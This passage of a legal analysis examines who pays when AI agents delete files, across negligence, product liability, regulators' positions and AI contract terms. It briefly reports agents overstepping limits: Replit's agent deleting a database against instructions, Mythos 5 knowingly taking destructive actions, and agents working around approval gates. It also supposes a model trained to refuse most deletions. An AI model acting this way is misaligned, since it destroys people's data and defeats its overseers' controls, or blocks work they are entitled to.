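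A missing recovery period is also easier to prove than poor training, so the difficulty of proving fault mainly protects the developer. If customers proved 70% of their claims about a missing recovery period, the deployer would expect to owe at least 3,500 and would always delay deletion.

The withdrawn directive could have changed the developer's decision. Suppose customers can prove careless training half of the time. Under the directive's presumption of causation, the developer would also pay for deletions that training would not have prevented, unless it could prove that training would have made no difference. Its expected liability would rise from 2,500 towards 5,000, and it would train the model if it failed to rebut the presumption in more than 60% of those additional cases. Because the storage agent is not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if a court found causation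 excessively difficult to prove.

However, even a presumption that nobody could rebut would not be enough if customers could prove careless training less than 40% of the time. To show fault, customers would need the developer's test results and training records, and the draft allowed courts to order disclosure of these only for high-risk systems.

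## Negligence, agency and product claims in common-law countries

In the United States, a stranger whose records an AI agent has deleted would normally sue for negligence. Ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers there, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress has passed nothing like the EU's new Product Liability Directive, so state judges have made most of the rules case by case. England, Canada, Australia and Singapore share this common-law tradition but differ on some points that matter for agents.

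A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and loss. Breach and causation are the easier elements to prove against the storage deployer. Many claims would fail on duty, because courts rarely impose a duty of care for purely financial harm.

### The claim against the deployer

Suppose the storage agent empties a folder holding a customer's records, and the deployer has kept no recoverable copy. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The customer's lawyer could argue, as under the EU directive, that a recovery period is an inexpensive and familiar safeguard against a known danger. The customer would not have to explain why the model chose that folder. Courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, as Ramakrishnan notes, and can find a driver careless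 without understanding the driver's brain.

Causation is fairly simple when the precaution at issue is a recovery period for deleted files. If the customer noticed the loss after 20 days, a 30-day period would have saved the records, but a 10-day period would not. The parties would therefore argue about how long a careful deployer keeps deleted files. The deployer has more room to dispute causation when the missing precaution is an approval gate, because a busy operator might have approved the deletion anyway.

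American law generally requires reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of injury or property damage, but it imposes no general duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss. Ramakrishnan illustrates this limit with two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller. The firm that had chartered the boat lost money while the boat was out of use, but could not recover from the dry dock because someone else owned the boat. In *Ultramares* (1931), a lender relied on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants.

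The storage customer is in much the same position as the firm that chartered the boat. The records were in the small business's account, so a court could find that the agent damaged only the business's files and that the customer merely lost money as a result.

Even a customer who owned the records would have to show that deleting data damages property, and courts have answered related questions differently. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court allowed an insurance agent to sue for conversion, a wrongful interference with property, over electronic records on a computer system that the insurer had taken back. In *Your Response v. Datateam* (2014), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a firm withhold a client's database until the client paid, because nobody can physically possess a database. Neither case was about careless deletion, so a deployer cannot be sure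 how a court would treat it.

| What the agent does | Probable treatment in an American negligence claim |
|---|---|
| Erases an allergy from a medical record, and the patient suffers an injury | Physical harm, so the ordinary duty of care applies |
| Deletes the only copy of a stranger's own files | Property damage or pure economic loss, depending on the court |
| Deletes a business's files, which costs the business's customer money | Pure economic loss, usually no claim |
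| Tricks a stranger into sending money | Pure economic loss, usually no claim |
| Publishes a stranger's private information | Usually no claim, because the privacy tort requires more than carelessness |
| Repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it | Usually no claim for the cost of investigating |

Judges impose this limit because one careless act can cost thousands of people money, and a defendant could owe far more than its fault seems to justify. But the limit can be arbitrary. In the English case *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors cut a factory's electricity cable. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches while the power was off.

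Other common-law countries differ in how strictly they limit claims for purely financial loss. In *Maple Leaf Foods* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court rejected a claim by sandwich-shop franchisees whose business suffered when their meat supplier recalled its products. Australia's High Court allowed a claim in *Perre v. Apand* (1999). A company had supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and a quarantine rule then shut neighbouring growers out of an important market, although their own crops were healthy. The growers won partly because they could not have protected themselves. Someone who has never heard of the agent that deleted their records could make the same argument. Singapore's courts have used one test of duty for every kind of loss since *Spandeck* (2007), so a claim there does not fail just because the loss is purely financial. A deployer therefore has somewhat more reason to protect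 strangers' records in Australia or Singapore than in Canada or New York.

### The claim against the developer

Suing the developer is harder at every step. The customer would have to show that a careful developer would have trained or tested the model differently, and that doing so would have prevented the deletion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that many claims will fail at the second step because nobody can trace a harmful act back through a model to a missing test.

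Ramakrishnan replies that judges often require less proof of causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. When a manufacturer fails to give a warning, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), a federal appeals court went further. It said that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may find that the carelessness caused it. In an older case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The ship's owner had to pay full damages, although a search might well have failed.

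In the storage example, the approach in *Zuchowicz* would work much like the presumption of causation in the EU's withdrawn directive. A careless developer could be liable even for deletions that training would not have prevented, which gives it a stronger reason to train the model.

The limit on recovery for pure economic loss also protects developers. Ramakrishnan describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a stranger because its developer was careless. Existing negligence law gives the stranger no claim against the developer, a gap he calls a "remedial black hole". He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to prevent financial loss, or even fraud, because it could make a programming teacher liable for a student's later crimes.

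He supports this duty by arguing that developers have promised governments they will guard against such behaviour, that they made the agents, and that most people would probably think them responsible. New York's highest court took a similar step in *Moore Charitable Foundation* (2023), when it let fraud victims sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who defrauded them. Their loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud.

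The proposed duty would help only some owners of deleted files. An agent that misreads a folder name has made a mistake that would not make a person a criminal. The owner's claim is much stronger if the agent understands that the files belong to someone else and deletes them anyway to finish its task. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its destructive actions were transgressive is the kind of evidence a claimant would want. The duty would therefore give developers most reason to prevent knowing violations and less reason to prevent confusion, although both can destroy the same file. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also describes important gaps in current liability for agents, especially for model developers.

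### Is an AI system a product?

American product liability also covers only harm to people or property, and it applies only if the AI system is a product rather than a service.

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued Google and the maker of Character A.I., an app whose users talk to AI-generated characters, alleging that her 14-year-old son became addicted to the app and then died by suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product claims in May 2025 because the alleged harms came from defects in the app's design. Courts do not usually treat ideas and expression as products, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, so a claim about how the app works is stronger than a claim about what a character said.

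The judge also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, since the mother alleged that Google had helped build its models into the app. This matters for developers whose models run inside other firms' agents. But the judge was only deciding whether the case could continue. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so no jury considered whether the app was defective.

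Courts have disagreed about whether other software counts as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) connects *Garcia* to the federal litigation over social media addiction, in which a California judge had treated certain platform features as products in 2023. A Missouri appeals court treated a ride-hailing app as a product in 2025. However, a California state judge held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but let negligence claims proceed. Ramakrishnan considers the question unsettled for AI models, and the many pending lawsuits against OpenAI may give courts a chance to answer it.

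Even if AI systems are products, the storage deployer might escape American product liability, which generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution. The deployer sells a clean-up service and has its own staff run the agent. The EU directive would probably treat the same firm as a manufacturer. Product liability also does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so it would not have covered Anthropic's false police tip, which came from a test. Negligence can apply in all these situations.

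The developer distributes its model, but American law usually holds the supplier of a non-defective component liable only if it substantially helped to build the component into a defective product. A developer that advises a customer on an agent that deletes data therefore takes on more risk than one that only sells access to its model. This rule could discourage developers from giving advice that would make agents safer.

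### Could a missing safeguard be a design defect?

American courts use two main tests for a defective design. One asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other compares the risks and benefits of the design. Many states require the claimant to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. In California, once the claimant proves that the design caused the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Jurors there would consider these factors:

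| Factor | Delayed deletion | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the harm | Permanent loss of the only copy | The same, plus payments and disclosures |
| Likelihood of the harm | Falls by half in the storage example | Falls only if the operator reads the requests |
| Feasibility | Common in storage software | Already the default in some coding agents |
| Cost | 3,000 a year | Staff time for every request |
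| Disadvantages | The data can leak in the meantime | Slower work and many false alarms |

Delayed deletion is a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative design because, in the storage example, it prevents more harm than it costs, whether or not the developer has trained its model to be careful. A deployer would have to show that its customers needed immediate deletion. Requiring approval for every action would probably not qualify as a reasonable alternative design, but requiring it only for irreversible actions has a better chance.

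The consumer-expectations test may work badly for people harmed by a product they did not buy. In 1998 a federal appeals court applied it to a claim by victims of a bomb made from fertiliser. They lost their case against the manufacturer because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a storage client may expect and want files to be deleted immediately. If a court considers only that client's expectations, someone else who owns the deleted records loses.

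Ramakrishnan also doubts that "design" describes what goes wrong with many models. Training sets a model's internal values automatically, so developers do not choose them one by one. A claimant may argue that the developer tested too little, without objecting to any design choice. Design claims also fit human supervision poorly, because they cover only the software. How carefully staff must read approval requests depends on how many false alarms the software produces, and negligence lets jurors judge the software and the staff's conduct together. A design claim is better suited to a recovery period, a visible feature that the maker either included or left out.

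Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more optimistic about product law, arguing that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and need only targeted changes to the rules. He would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a maker is liable even if it was careful. This would give developers a reason to check their data closely. Ramakrishnan thinks the category fits badly, because a manufacturing defect normally affects one faulty item, whereas a flaw in a model affects every copy. A claimant would still have to show that the inadequate data caused a particular deletion.

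### Judging the agent's own "negligence"

Some scholars, including Anat Lior, would treat an AI agent more like an employee. The firms behind it would be vicariously liable for anything it did that would be a tort if a person did it, however careful the firms had been. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected this approach for English law, but it would help victims of an agent's fraud, who now have no claim in negligence. Like other forms of strict liability, it would also give firms a reason to take precautions that a court would not have thought to require.

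An employer is not normally vicariously liable for a wrong unrelated to an employee's work. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation. Its user would probably not be vicariously liable. A developer would probably not be vicariously liable for an open-source model that strangers run on their own computers either, since the model no longer acts on the developer's behalf.

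It is harder to decide when an agent has been negligent. A court can ask what a careful clerk would have done before emptying a folder, but many agents do work that no person does in the same way. Some scholars suggest comparing error rates instead. Ramakrishnan calls the difficulty of choosing a comparison the baseline problem. If nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate will match the profession's, so by this test the model can never be negligent. If a court compares an agent with other agents, it has to decide whether to include older models, models with different tools, or models that do different jobs.

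Under a statistical baseline, a firm can also escape liability after skipping a cheap precaution. Suppose human clerks wrongly delete one folder in 10,000 and the storage agent wrongly deletes one in 50,000. Because the agent makes fewer errors than the clerks, the deployer would owe nothing, even if a recovery period could have saved most of the folders the agent deleted.

Judging each agent separately can also miss mistakes in how a firm connects them. Suppose one model reads a client's note that a folder is important, and another model that never received the note deletes the folder. Each may have acted reasonably given the information it had, but the deployer was careless because it did not pass the note along. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks courts should judge the firm's conduct rather than the model's. His objection is strongest when vicarious liability replaces ordinary negligence.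 If victims could sue under either, the deployer would remain liable for its own mistakes.

### Negligence or strict liability?

Weil would make developers strictly liable for some harms from advanced AI. He argues that negligence law cannot deal with a model that behaves in ways nobody could have predicted or prevented, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2014 about a drug that was allegedly too dangerous to sell at all.

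This is a good answer for the decision to release a model, but it does not solve the earlier problem that negligence places no limit on how often firms use a reasonably safe agent. Jurors are unlikely to find a firm careless for running one more routine clean-up.

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that developers may withhold useful abilities if they pay for all the harm but earn only an access fee. In the storage case, a developer might train its model to refuse most deletions, including those that people request to protect their privacy. Weil would use subsidies to reward developers for benefits that go to others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by blocking each risky use. The subsidy would have to reward particular abilities in particular situations, which would be very difficult for a government to arrange.

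### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan accepts that victims may struggle to prove a developer's carelessness, because the best experts often work for AI companies, used to work for them or depend on them for access to models. He therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which jurors could find a developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness if its model behaves in a clearly flawed way. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care.

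Courts could define a malfunction as something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or as a breach of a clear safety expectation. An agent that deletes files after being explicitly told not to would probably meet the second definition, but one that misinterprets "remove the old folders" might not. The doctrine would only help victims prove carelessness, so those with purely financial losses would still need a court to recognise a duty of care.

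He also warns that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. A developer can present its tests as evidence of care, but if they reveal a problem, they also help victims prove their claims. A developer that knew of a danger and ignored it may also owe punitive damages. Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that a model causes harm would still cost its developer money.

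The storage example shows both the danger and how a malfunction doctrine might reduce it. Suppose the deployer delays deletion, and the developer can train its model properly only after a test that costs 500. If the developer skips the test, customers can prove carelessness 30% of the time, or 60% under the doctrine. If it finds a problem and ignores it, its own records let customers prove carelessness 80% of the time. Suppose also that under the doctrine, jurors wrongly blame a careful developer for 20% of the remaining deletions. A developer that loses in court pays the whole loss.

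| Developer's choice | Expected yearly cost under ordinary rules | Expected yearly cost with the malfunction doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test or train | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Tests, finds the problem and ignores it | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Tests and trains | 4,500 | 5,500 |

Under ordinary rules, the developer does best by not testing its model. The doctrine makes customers less dependent on internal records to prove their claims, so not testing becomes more expensive, and the developer tests and trains its model. This works only if jurors usually recognise a careful developer. If they wrongly blamed it for more than 30% of the remaining deletions, it would go back to not testing.

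The doctrine would also do little about problems that are expensive to fix. If training cost 9,000 instead of 4,000, the developer would still prefer not to test. Leading developers publish some worrying test results, so fear of lawsuits does not always stop them from testing. But Ramakrishnan concludes that changes to liability rules cannot fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He wants regulators or independent experts to check that developers investigate risks before harm occurs.

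### Firms that blame the agent

A firm might try to avoid all these rules by arguing that the agent acted on its own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. The chatbot, on the airline's website, had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages.

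The decision gives deployers a reason to check what their agents tell customers, but it protects third parties much less. Moffatt could recover a financial loss because he was a customer who had reasonably relied on the airline's information. A third party whose records an agent deletes usually hasn't relied on anything the deployer told them. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts, and an award this small would not justify many precautions by itself.

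Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another party. In the storage case, the developer could say that the deployer should not have given the agent permission to delete, and the deployer could say that the model failed to follow its instructions. With either argument, the court would at least be examining a decision that a firm made.

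AB 316 may not change many cases. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour in which the developer claimed the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when a family sued it over a teenager's suicide. The law still allows that argument and does not create a duty to prevent pure economic loss. It probably affects caution mainly by stopping developers and deployers from expecting greater AI autonomy to reduce their liability.

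British regulators have taken a similar position on agents that act for individual consumers. On 30 October 2026, the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on how existing law and regulation apply to these agents (DRCF, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, 2026). They had already agreed in an earlier paper that existing law applies to AI agents, according to Ashurst's *exploring risk and regulatory remits in the emerging landscape of agentic AI*. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect from firms that bring personal agents to market (letter published by DRCF, 2026).

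The statement does not give victims a new right to sue. It mainly affects deployers, which regulators can investigate even when no victim has a claim for damages. The pressure on individuals is greatest in finance. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority has reminded firms that when they use agents, regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. A manager at a bank cannot hand those obligations to the developer, but has good reason to ask the developer for test results and a contract that pays the bank if the model fails.

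## Indemnities, liability caps and disclaimers in AI contracts

Under their standard terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not promise to compensate business customers when a model fails, so a customer such as a bank has to negotiate for that protection. The standard terms mainly cover claims that a model has infringed copyright or other intellectual property. If an agent deletes a third party's files, the deployer will usually bear most or all of the cost.

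### What each side promises

As of November 2026, clause K.1 of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires Anthropic to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of its models, or the models' output, violates intellectual property rights, and to pay any resulting judgment. Clause K.2 requires the customer to indemnify Anthropic for third-party claims related to the customer's data and inputs, or to uses that Anthropic prohibits. Neither clause clearly covers losses caused by an agent that misreads a folder name during a permitted task.

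OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 offers similar protection but requires more of the customer. Under clause 13.2, the customer indemnifies OpenAI for any third-party claim related to the customer's applications, which would include the storage agent. OpenAI's *Business Terms* of 2023 had the same rule. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated record of the version dated 1 January 2026, shows that OpenAI has kept the intellectual property indemnity, the cap on damages and the exclusion of indirect losses.

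| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier indemnifies | Intellectual property claims (13.1) | Intellectual property claims (K.1) |
| Customer indemnifies | Claims related to its applications, its content or breaches of the agreement (13.2) | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to prohibited uses (K.2) |
| Most that either firm owes the other | Payments over the previous 12 months (14.2) | Fees over the previous 12 months (L.3.a) |
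| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid fees | Indemnities (L.3.b) |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, lost profits (14.1) | The same, and lost data (L.3.a) |

Google and its customers also indemnify each other. Clause 4(c) of Google Cloud's *Service Terms* refers to Google's indemnity for intellectual property claims and the customer's indemnity for its own use of the services.

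Microsoft made a similar promise about copyright to its paying customers in September 2023. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Adobe, IBM and Shutterstock among other firms that had done so by the end of that year. These promises generally did not cover users of free versions.

A deployer could easily overestimate what these promises cover. Google Cloud (2026) published a list of "indemnified services" in April that included several products for building agents, but the company describes the indemnity as protection against claims like copyright infringement, over training data or output. Google may pay if an agent built with one of these products writes a plagiarised email, but this indemnity won't help if the agent sends a confidential email to the wrong person.

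Deployers get the least contractual protection for the newest features. OpenAI gives no indemnity for beta services under section 2 of its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, and its 2025 agreement disclaimed all liability for them. Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity* quotes a similar exclusion from earlier Google terms. A deployer that tries a new agent feature before its general release therefore takes on more of the risk when the developer knows least about how the feature can fail.

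Firms that sell finished agents may promise even less. Under its *Generative AI* terms, IPsoft, known for its customer service agent Amelia, does not cover intellectual property claims over what its AI features produce, and tells customers to review all outputs independently. Other vendors are adding protection. Linear makes project-management software that can run coding agents. Its *Terms Update Summary* (2026) announced indemnities for both sides from July, along with separate terms for its AI features.

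Surveys suggest that these terms are typical, except that large developers are unusually generous about copyright. TermScout, which rates contracts, reported in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability and only 33% indemnified customers against intellectual property claims. Exclusions of indirect loss are common well beyond AI. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* found them at 292 of 352 online platforms (83%), and its *Business User Indemnification Obligation* found indemnities from users at 233 (66%). Software produced both counts, so they are approximate.

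### Who has to supervise the agent

Section 14 of OpenAI's service terms now has a rule specifically for agents, which OpenAI calls "dots". ConductAtlas recorded the change on 30 September 2026. Users decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and are responsible for the actions it takes for them, including purchases. They must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the agent does.

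In 2023, OpenAI's general business terms told customers to evaluate outputs "by utilizing human review as appropriate", which naturally suggests closer supervision for an agent that can permanently delete files than for one that edits drafts. The 2025 agreement dropped the quoted words and made customers responsible for evaluating outputs. Anthropic also leaves it to customers to decide where human review is appropriate (clause D.3).

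None of these rules requires an approval gate or a recovery period. A user who supervises an agent closely is still responsible under section 14 if the agent deletes the wrong folder, so close supervision benefits the user only by reducing the number of accidents they have to pay for.

### Following a claim through the contracts

Suppose the storage deployer paid its developer 50,000 in fees over the past year. The agent then destroys records worth 1,000,000. Both firms are liable to the customers for the whole loss, and a court would set the developer's share at 40%.

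The customers will probably sue the deployer, because a missing recovery period is easier to prove than poor training. The deployer would pay them 1,000,000 and, without a contract, would recover 400,000 from the developer. Under terms like Anthropic's, it would recover at most 50,000, because the cap also applies to negligence and strict product liability claims (clause L.3.c).

The deployer might recover nothing, because Anthropic's list of excluded losses includes lost data. This could make it harder to recover compensation for permanent harm than for repairable harm. If an engineer restores a lost folder for 10,000, the deployer can argue that the bill is a direct cost of the failure, but if the folder can't be restored, the developer can argue that the whole claim is for lost data. Anthropic also accepts no liability for data lost because it suspended a customer's access (clause I.3.b),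 and a suspension could happen while an agent is halfway through moving files.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence, which means carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. A deployer might prove this if the developer knew that its model ignored instructions not to delete and released it anyway. But the evidence would be in the developer's records, and both companies send disputes to private arbitration. Few courts will therefore decide how these clauses apply to agents, and other deployers will learn little from each case.

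If the customers sue the developer instead, the deployer's indemnity matters most. Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, the deployer would have to repay OpenAI in full for a claim related to its application, and the cap would not apply. Under Anthropic's terms, the indemnity depends on whether the claim is "related to" data the deployer supplied. Anthropic could argue that it is, since the agent had to read a list of the deployer's files. If the indemnity does not apply, the cap may protect the deployer, because it limits what each firm owes the other.

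| Who pays the customers first | Terms between the firms | Developer's final bill | Deployer's final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either firm | None | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Deployer | Cap of 50,000 | 50,000 or less | 950,000 or more |
| Developer | Deployer indemnifies it in full | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Developer | Cap of 50,000 and no indemnity | 950,000 or more | 50,000 or less |

The table assumes that the cap covers claims for contribution, which the broad wording suggests but an arbitrator would have to confirm. With a cap and no indemnity, each firm's final bill depends mainly on which of them the customers sue. The customers will sue the firm that is easier to beat and able to pay, and they have no reason to consider which firm could have prevented the accident more cheaply.

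None of this binds the customers themselves, but some outsiders sign contracts with a developer. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for shops that supply product information to OpenAI, caps OpenAI's total liability to a shop at $1,000 and requires the shop to indemnify OpenAI. If other firms that agents deal with accept similar terms, fewer victims will have an unrestricted right to sue.

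### Legal limits on these clauses

In the EU, no contract can reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim under the Product Liability Directive. The law also restricts what firms can agree between themselves, but these limits protect people from injury much more than they protect data. One part of Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* caps damages at $10,000, with exceptions for fraud, indemnities, death or injury caused by negligence, and anything else the law does not allow a contract to limit.

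England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 makes a similar distinction. Where it applies, a business cannot exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, but it can limit liability for other negligent losses if the limit is reasonable.

California law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It does not let a firm contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, but businesses can usually cap what they owe each other for ordinary carelessness. California courts have also been reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected firm's own active negligence. A deployer could therefore argue that its promise to indemnify OpenAI does not cover harm from OpenAI's own careless training. If it succeeded, the developer would still have some reason to take care.

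### The storage example with a full indemnity

Suppose both storage firms are strictly liable to the customers, damages cover the whole loss, and the deployer has agreed to repay everything the developer has to pay. If the deployer can afford this, the developer's expected liability is zero whatever it does. The deployer bears all the expected harm and the cost of its own precaution.

| Precautions taken | Developer's cost | Deployer's cost | Total |
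|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Deployer's only | 0 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Both, with no payment to the developer | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Both, if the deployer pays 4,500 for the training | −500 | 12,500 | 12,000 |

The deployer will delay deletion, because this costs it 3,000 and saves it 10,000. The developer will not train its model unless it is paid to. Training would save the deployer another 5,000 in expected damages, so the deployer would pay up to that amount, and the developer would accept anything over 4,000. At a price of 4,500, each firm is 500 better off than with delayed deletion alone.

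The effect of the indemnity depends on the liability rule it replaces. When the firms shared strict liability equally, only one of them took its precaution, and if that was the developer, the total cost was 14,000. The indemnity at least ensures that the deployer acts. Under negligence, however, both firms took care without any payment, so the indemnity raises the total cost from 12,000 to 13,000 by removing the developer's reason to train. The deployer would then have even more reason to buy the training, and would pay up to 10,000 for it, because neither firm would owe anything once both had taken reasonable care.

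Even if the firms bargain perfectly, they will consider only the losses that the deployer expects to pay for. Under strict liability, the training is worth 0.5% of average damages to the deployer, so the firms will agree to it only if average damages are at least 800,000. If customers recover 350,000 on average, the deployer still delays deletion but would pay at most 1,750 for the training.

### Why the firms may not make the deal

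The main obstacle is that the deployer cannot tell whether it got the training it paid for. Suppose it pays 4,500 and the developer keeps the money without training the model. The yearly chance of a wrongful deletion stays at 1% instead of falling to 0.5%. Over ten years, the deployer would have a 90% chance of seeing no accident, compared with 95% if the developer had done the training, so it could infer very little from a clean record. A developer with 10,000 such customers would see about 100 accidents a year instead of 50, and would know how much it had saved by skipping the training.

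Customers who expect this will not pay, as in De Chiara and colleagues' model. A warranty could help. OpenAI guarantees in clause 12.1 of its 2025 agreement that its services match their documentation in all important respects. If OpenAI documented a maximum rate of unapproved deletions on a named test, a deployer could check the claim and complain if it was false, although any damages would still be capped. Anthropic provides its services "as is" and gives no equivalent warranty (clause L.2). TermScout found a warranty about documentation in only 17% of AI contracts.

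Standard terms are a second obstacle. A small deployer accepts them online, and they contain no clause that lets it order a more cautious model. Anthropic can also change its terms on 30 days' notice without the customer's signature, though not retroactively (clause M.3). In the storage example, the two firms would gain a total of 1,000 a year from the deal, which would not pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. A standard option with a published price would avoid this legal cost, but the free-rider problem described earlier would remain.

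A deployer's weak bargaining power may matter less than it seems. A developer that could dictate every term would still profit by charging 5,000 for training that costs it 4,000. Its power would affect which firm gets the gain but not whether the training happens. A developer that accepted more liability could also raise its prices to cover the cost. Weak bargaining power does more harm when quality is hidden, because a deployer with few alternative suppliers cannot insist on tests or inspections, or that the developer bear part of the loss.

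### Do these contracts put the risk in the right place?

There is a good argument for making the deployer pay when an AI agent deletes something it shouldn't. The deployer decides whether the agent can delete anything, knows which folders matter and can add a recovery period without the developer's help. A developer that serves thousands of firms cannot inspect all their permissions. If it had to pay for their accidents, it might block useful deletions for everyone, or charge careful deployers as much as careless ones. Splitting the cost equally would leave both firms with too little reason to prevent accidents. A deployer that bears the full cost will also look for a safer model, so developers would compete on safety as long as their customers could compare them.

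OpenAI's rule for agents fits the first part of this argument because it ties users' responsibility to the access and instructions they choose. But under the rule, users are equally responsible when they set sensible limits and the model does not follow them. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database after he had told it to make no changes, the agent's behaviour was part of the failure. Contracts that assigned liability according to control would hold deployers liable for excessive permissions and missing backups, and developers liable for models that act against clear instructions or work around an approval gate. None of the terms compared here makes this distinction for harmful actions.

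Anthropic's narrower customer indemnity comes closer, because customers must cover claims arising from prohibited uses but not every claim about their applications. In practice, the liability cap removes much of this benefit. If the deployer pays the customers and can recover at most 50,000 from the developer, the training reduces the developer's expected payment by only 0.5% of 50,000, or 250 a year. The training would pay for itself only if the cap were at least 800,000, or 16 years of fees. Fees are also a poor guide to possible harm, since a model can delete an irreplaceable folder in a single cheap call.

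The risk can also pass beyond the deployer. A business that buys an IPsoft agent is supposed to check everything it produces, although businesses buy such agents largely to avoid that work. Staff can check a draft reply before it goes out, but they can't check an action that the agent completes in a second unless the vendor has built in an approval gate.

The copyright promises show that contracts can also give developers a reason to take care. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise may work as a commitment. A developer that has to pay for infringement has more reason to prevent it, and customers who know this are more willing to use the product. The promises can encourage customers to take care too. OpenAI, for example, withdraws its protection if a customer disables, ignores or fails to use the relevant filters and safety features.

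A developer could use the same approach for deletions. Suppose it agreed to pay 90% of any loss, provided that the deployer kept deleted files recoverable for 30 days:

| Firm | Expected cost if it takes its precaution | Expected cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| Deployer | 3,500 | 10,000 |

Each row assumes the other firm takes its precaution, and the costs exclude any change in the developer's fees. The deployer keeps its recovery period because it would otherwise lose the cover and pay for every accident. The developer trains its model because it would otherwise pay for more accidents. If the developer raised its yearly fee by 9,000, both firms would be 500 better off than under the full indemnity. The deployer would need to know nothing about the training, and the developer would only need to check that the files were recoverable.

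Developers have reasons to hesitate, because they would have to verify recovery periods across thousands of customers, and one faulty update could cause losses for many of them in the same week. They could limit that exposure by starting with a few deployers whose settings they can check automatically, or by capping the total they would pay in a year. The cap would have to be high enough that the developer still paid at least 80% of the loss from an ordinary accident, because below that share skipping the training would again be cheaper.

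## Defendants who cannot pay, and insurance

Most versions of the storage example have assumed that whichever firm owes the customers 1,000,000 can pay it. But many deployers are small companies, and an agent with access to enough files can cause losses that exceed such a company's assets. A party is "judgment-proof" if it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages it owes. Shavell (1986) analyzed how this affects caution in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

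### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm can lose only what it has, so it treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to them. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 would lose the same amount by causing a $100,000 accident as by causing a $30,000 one.

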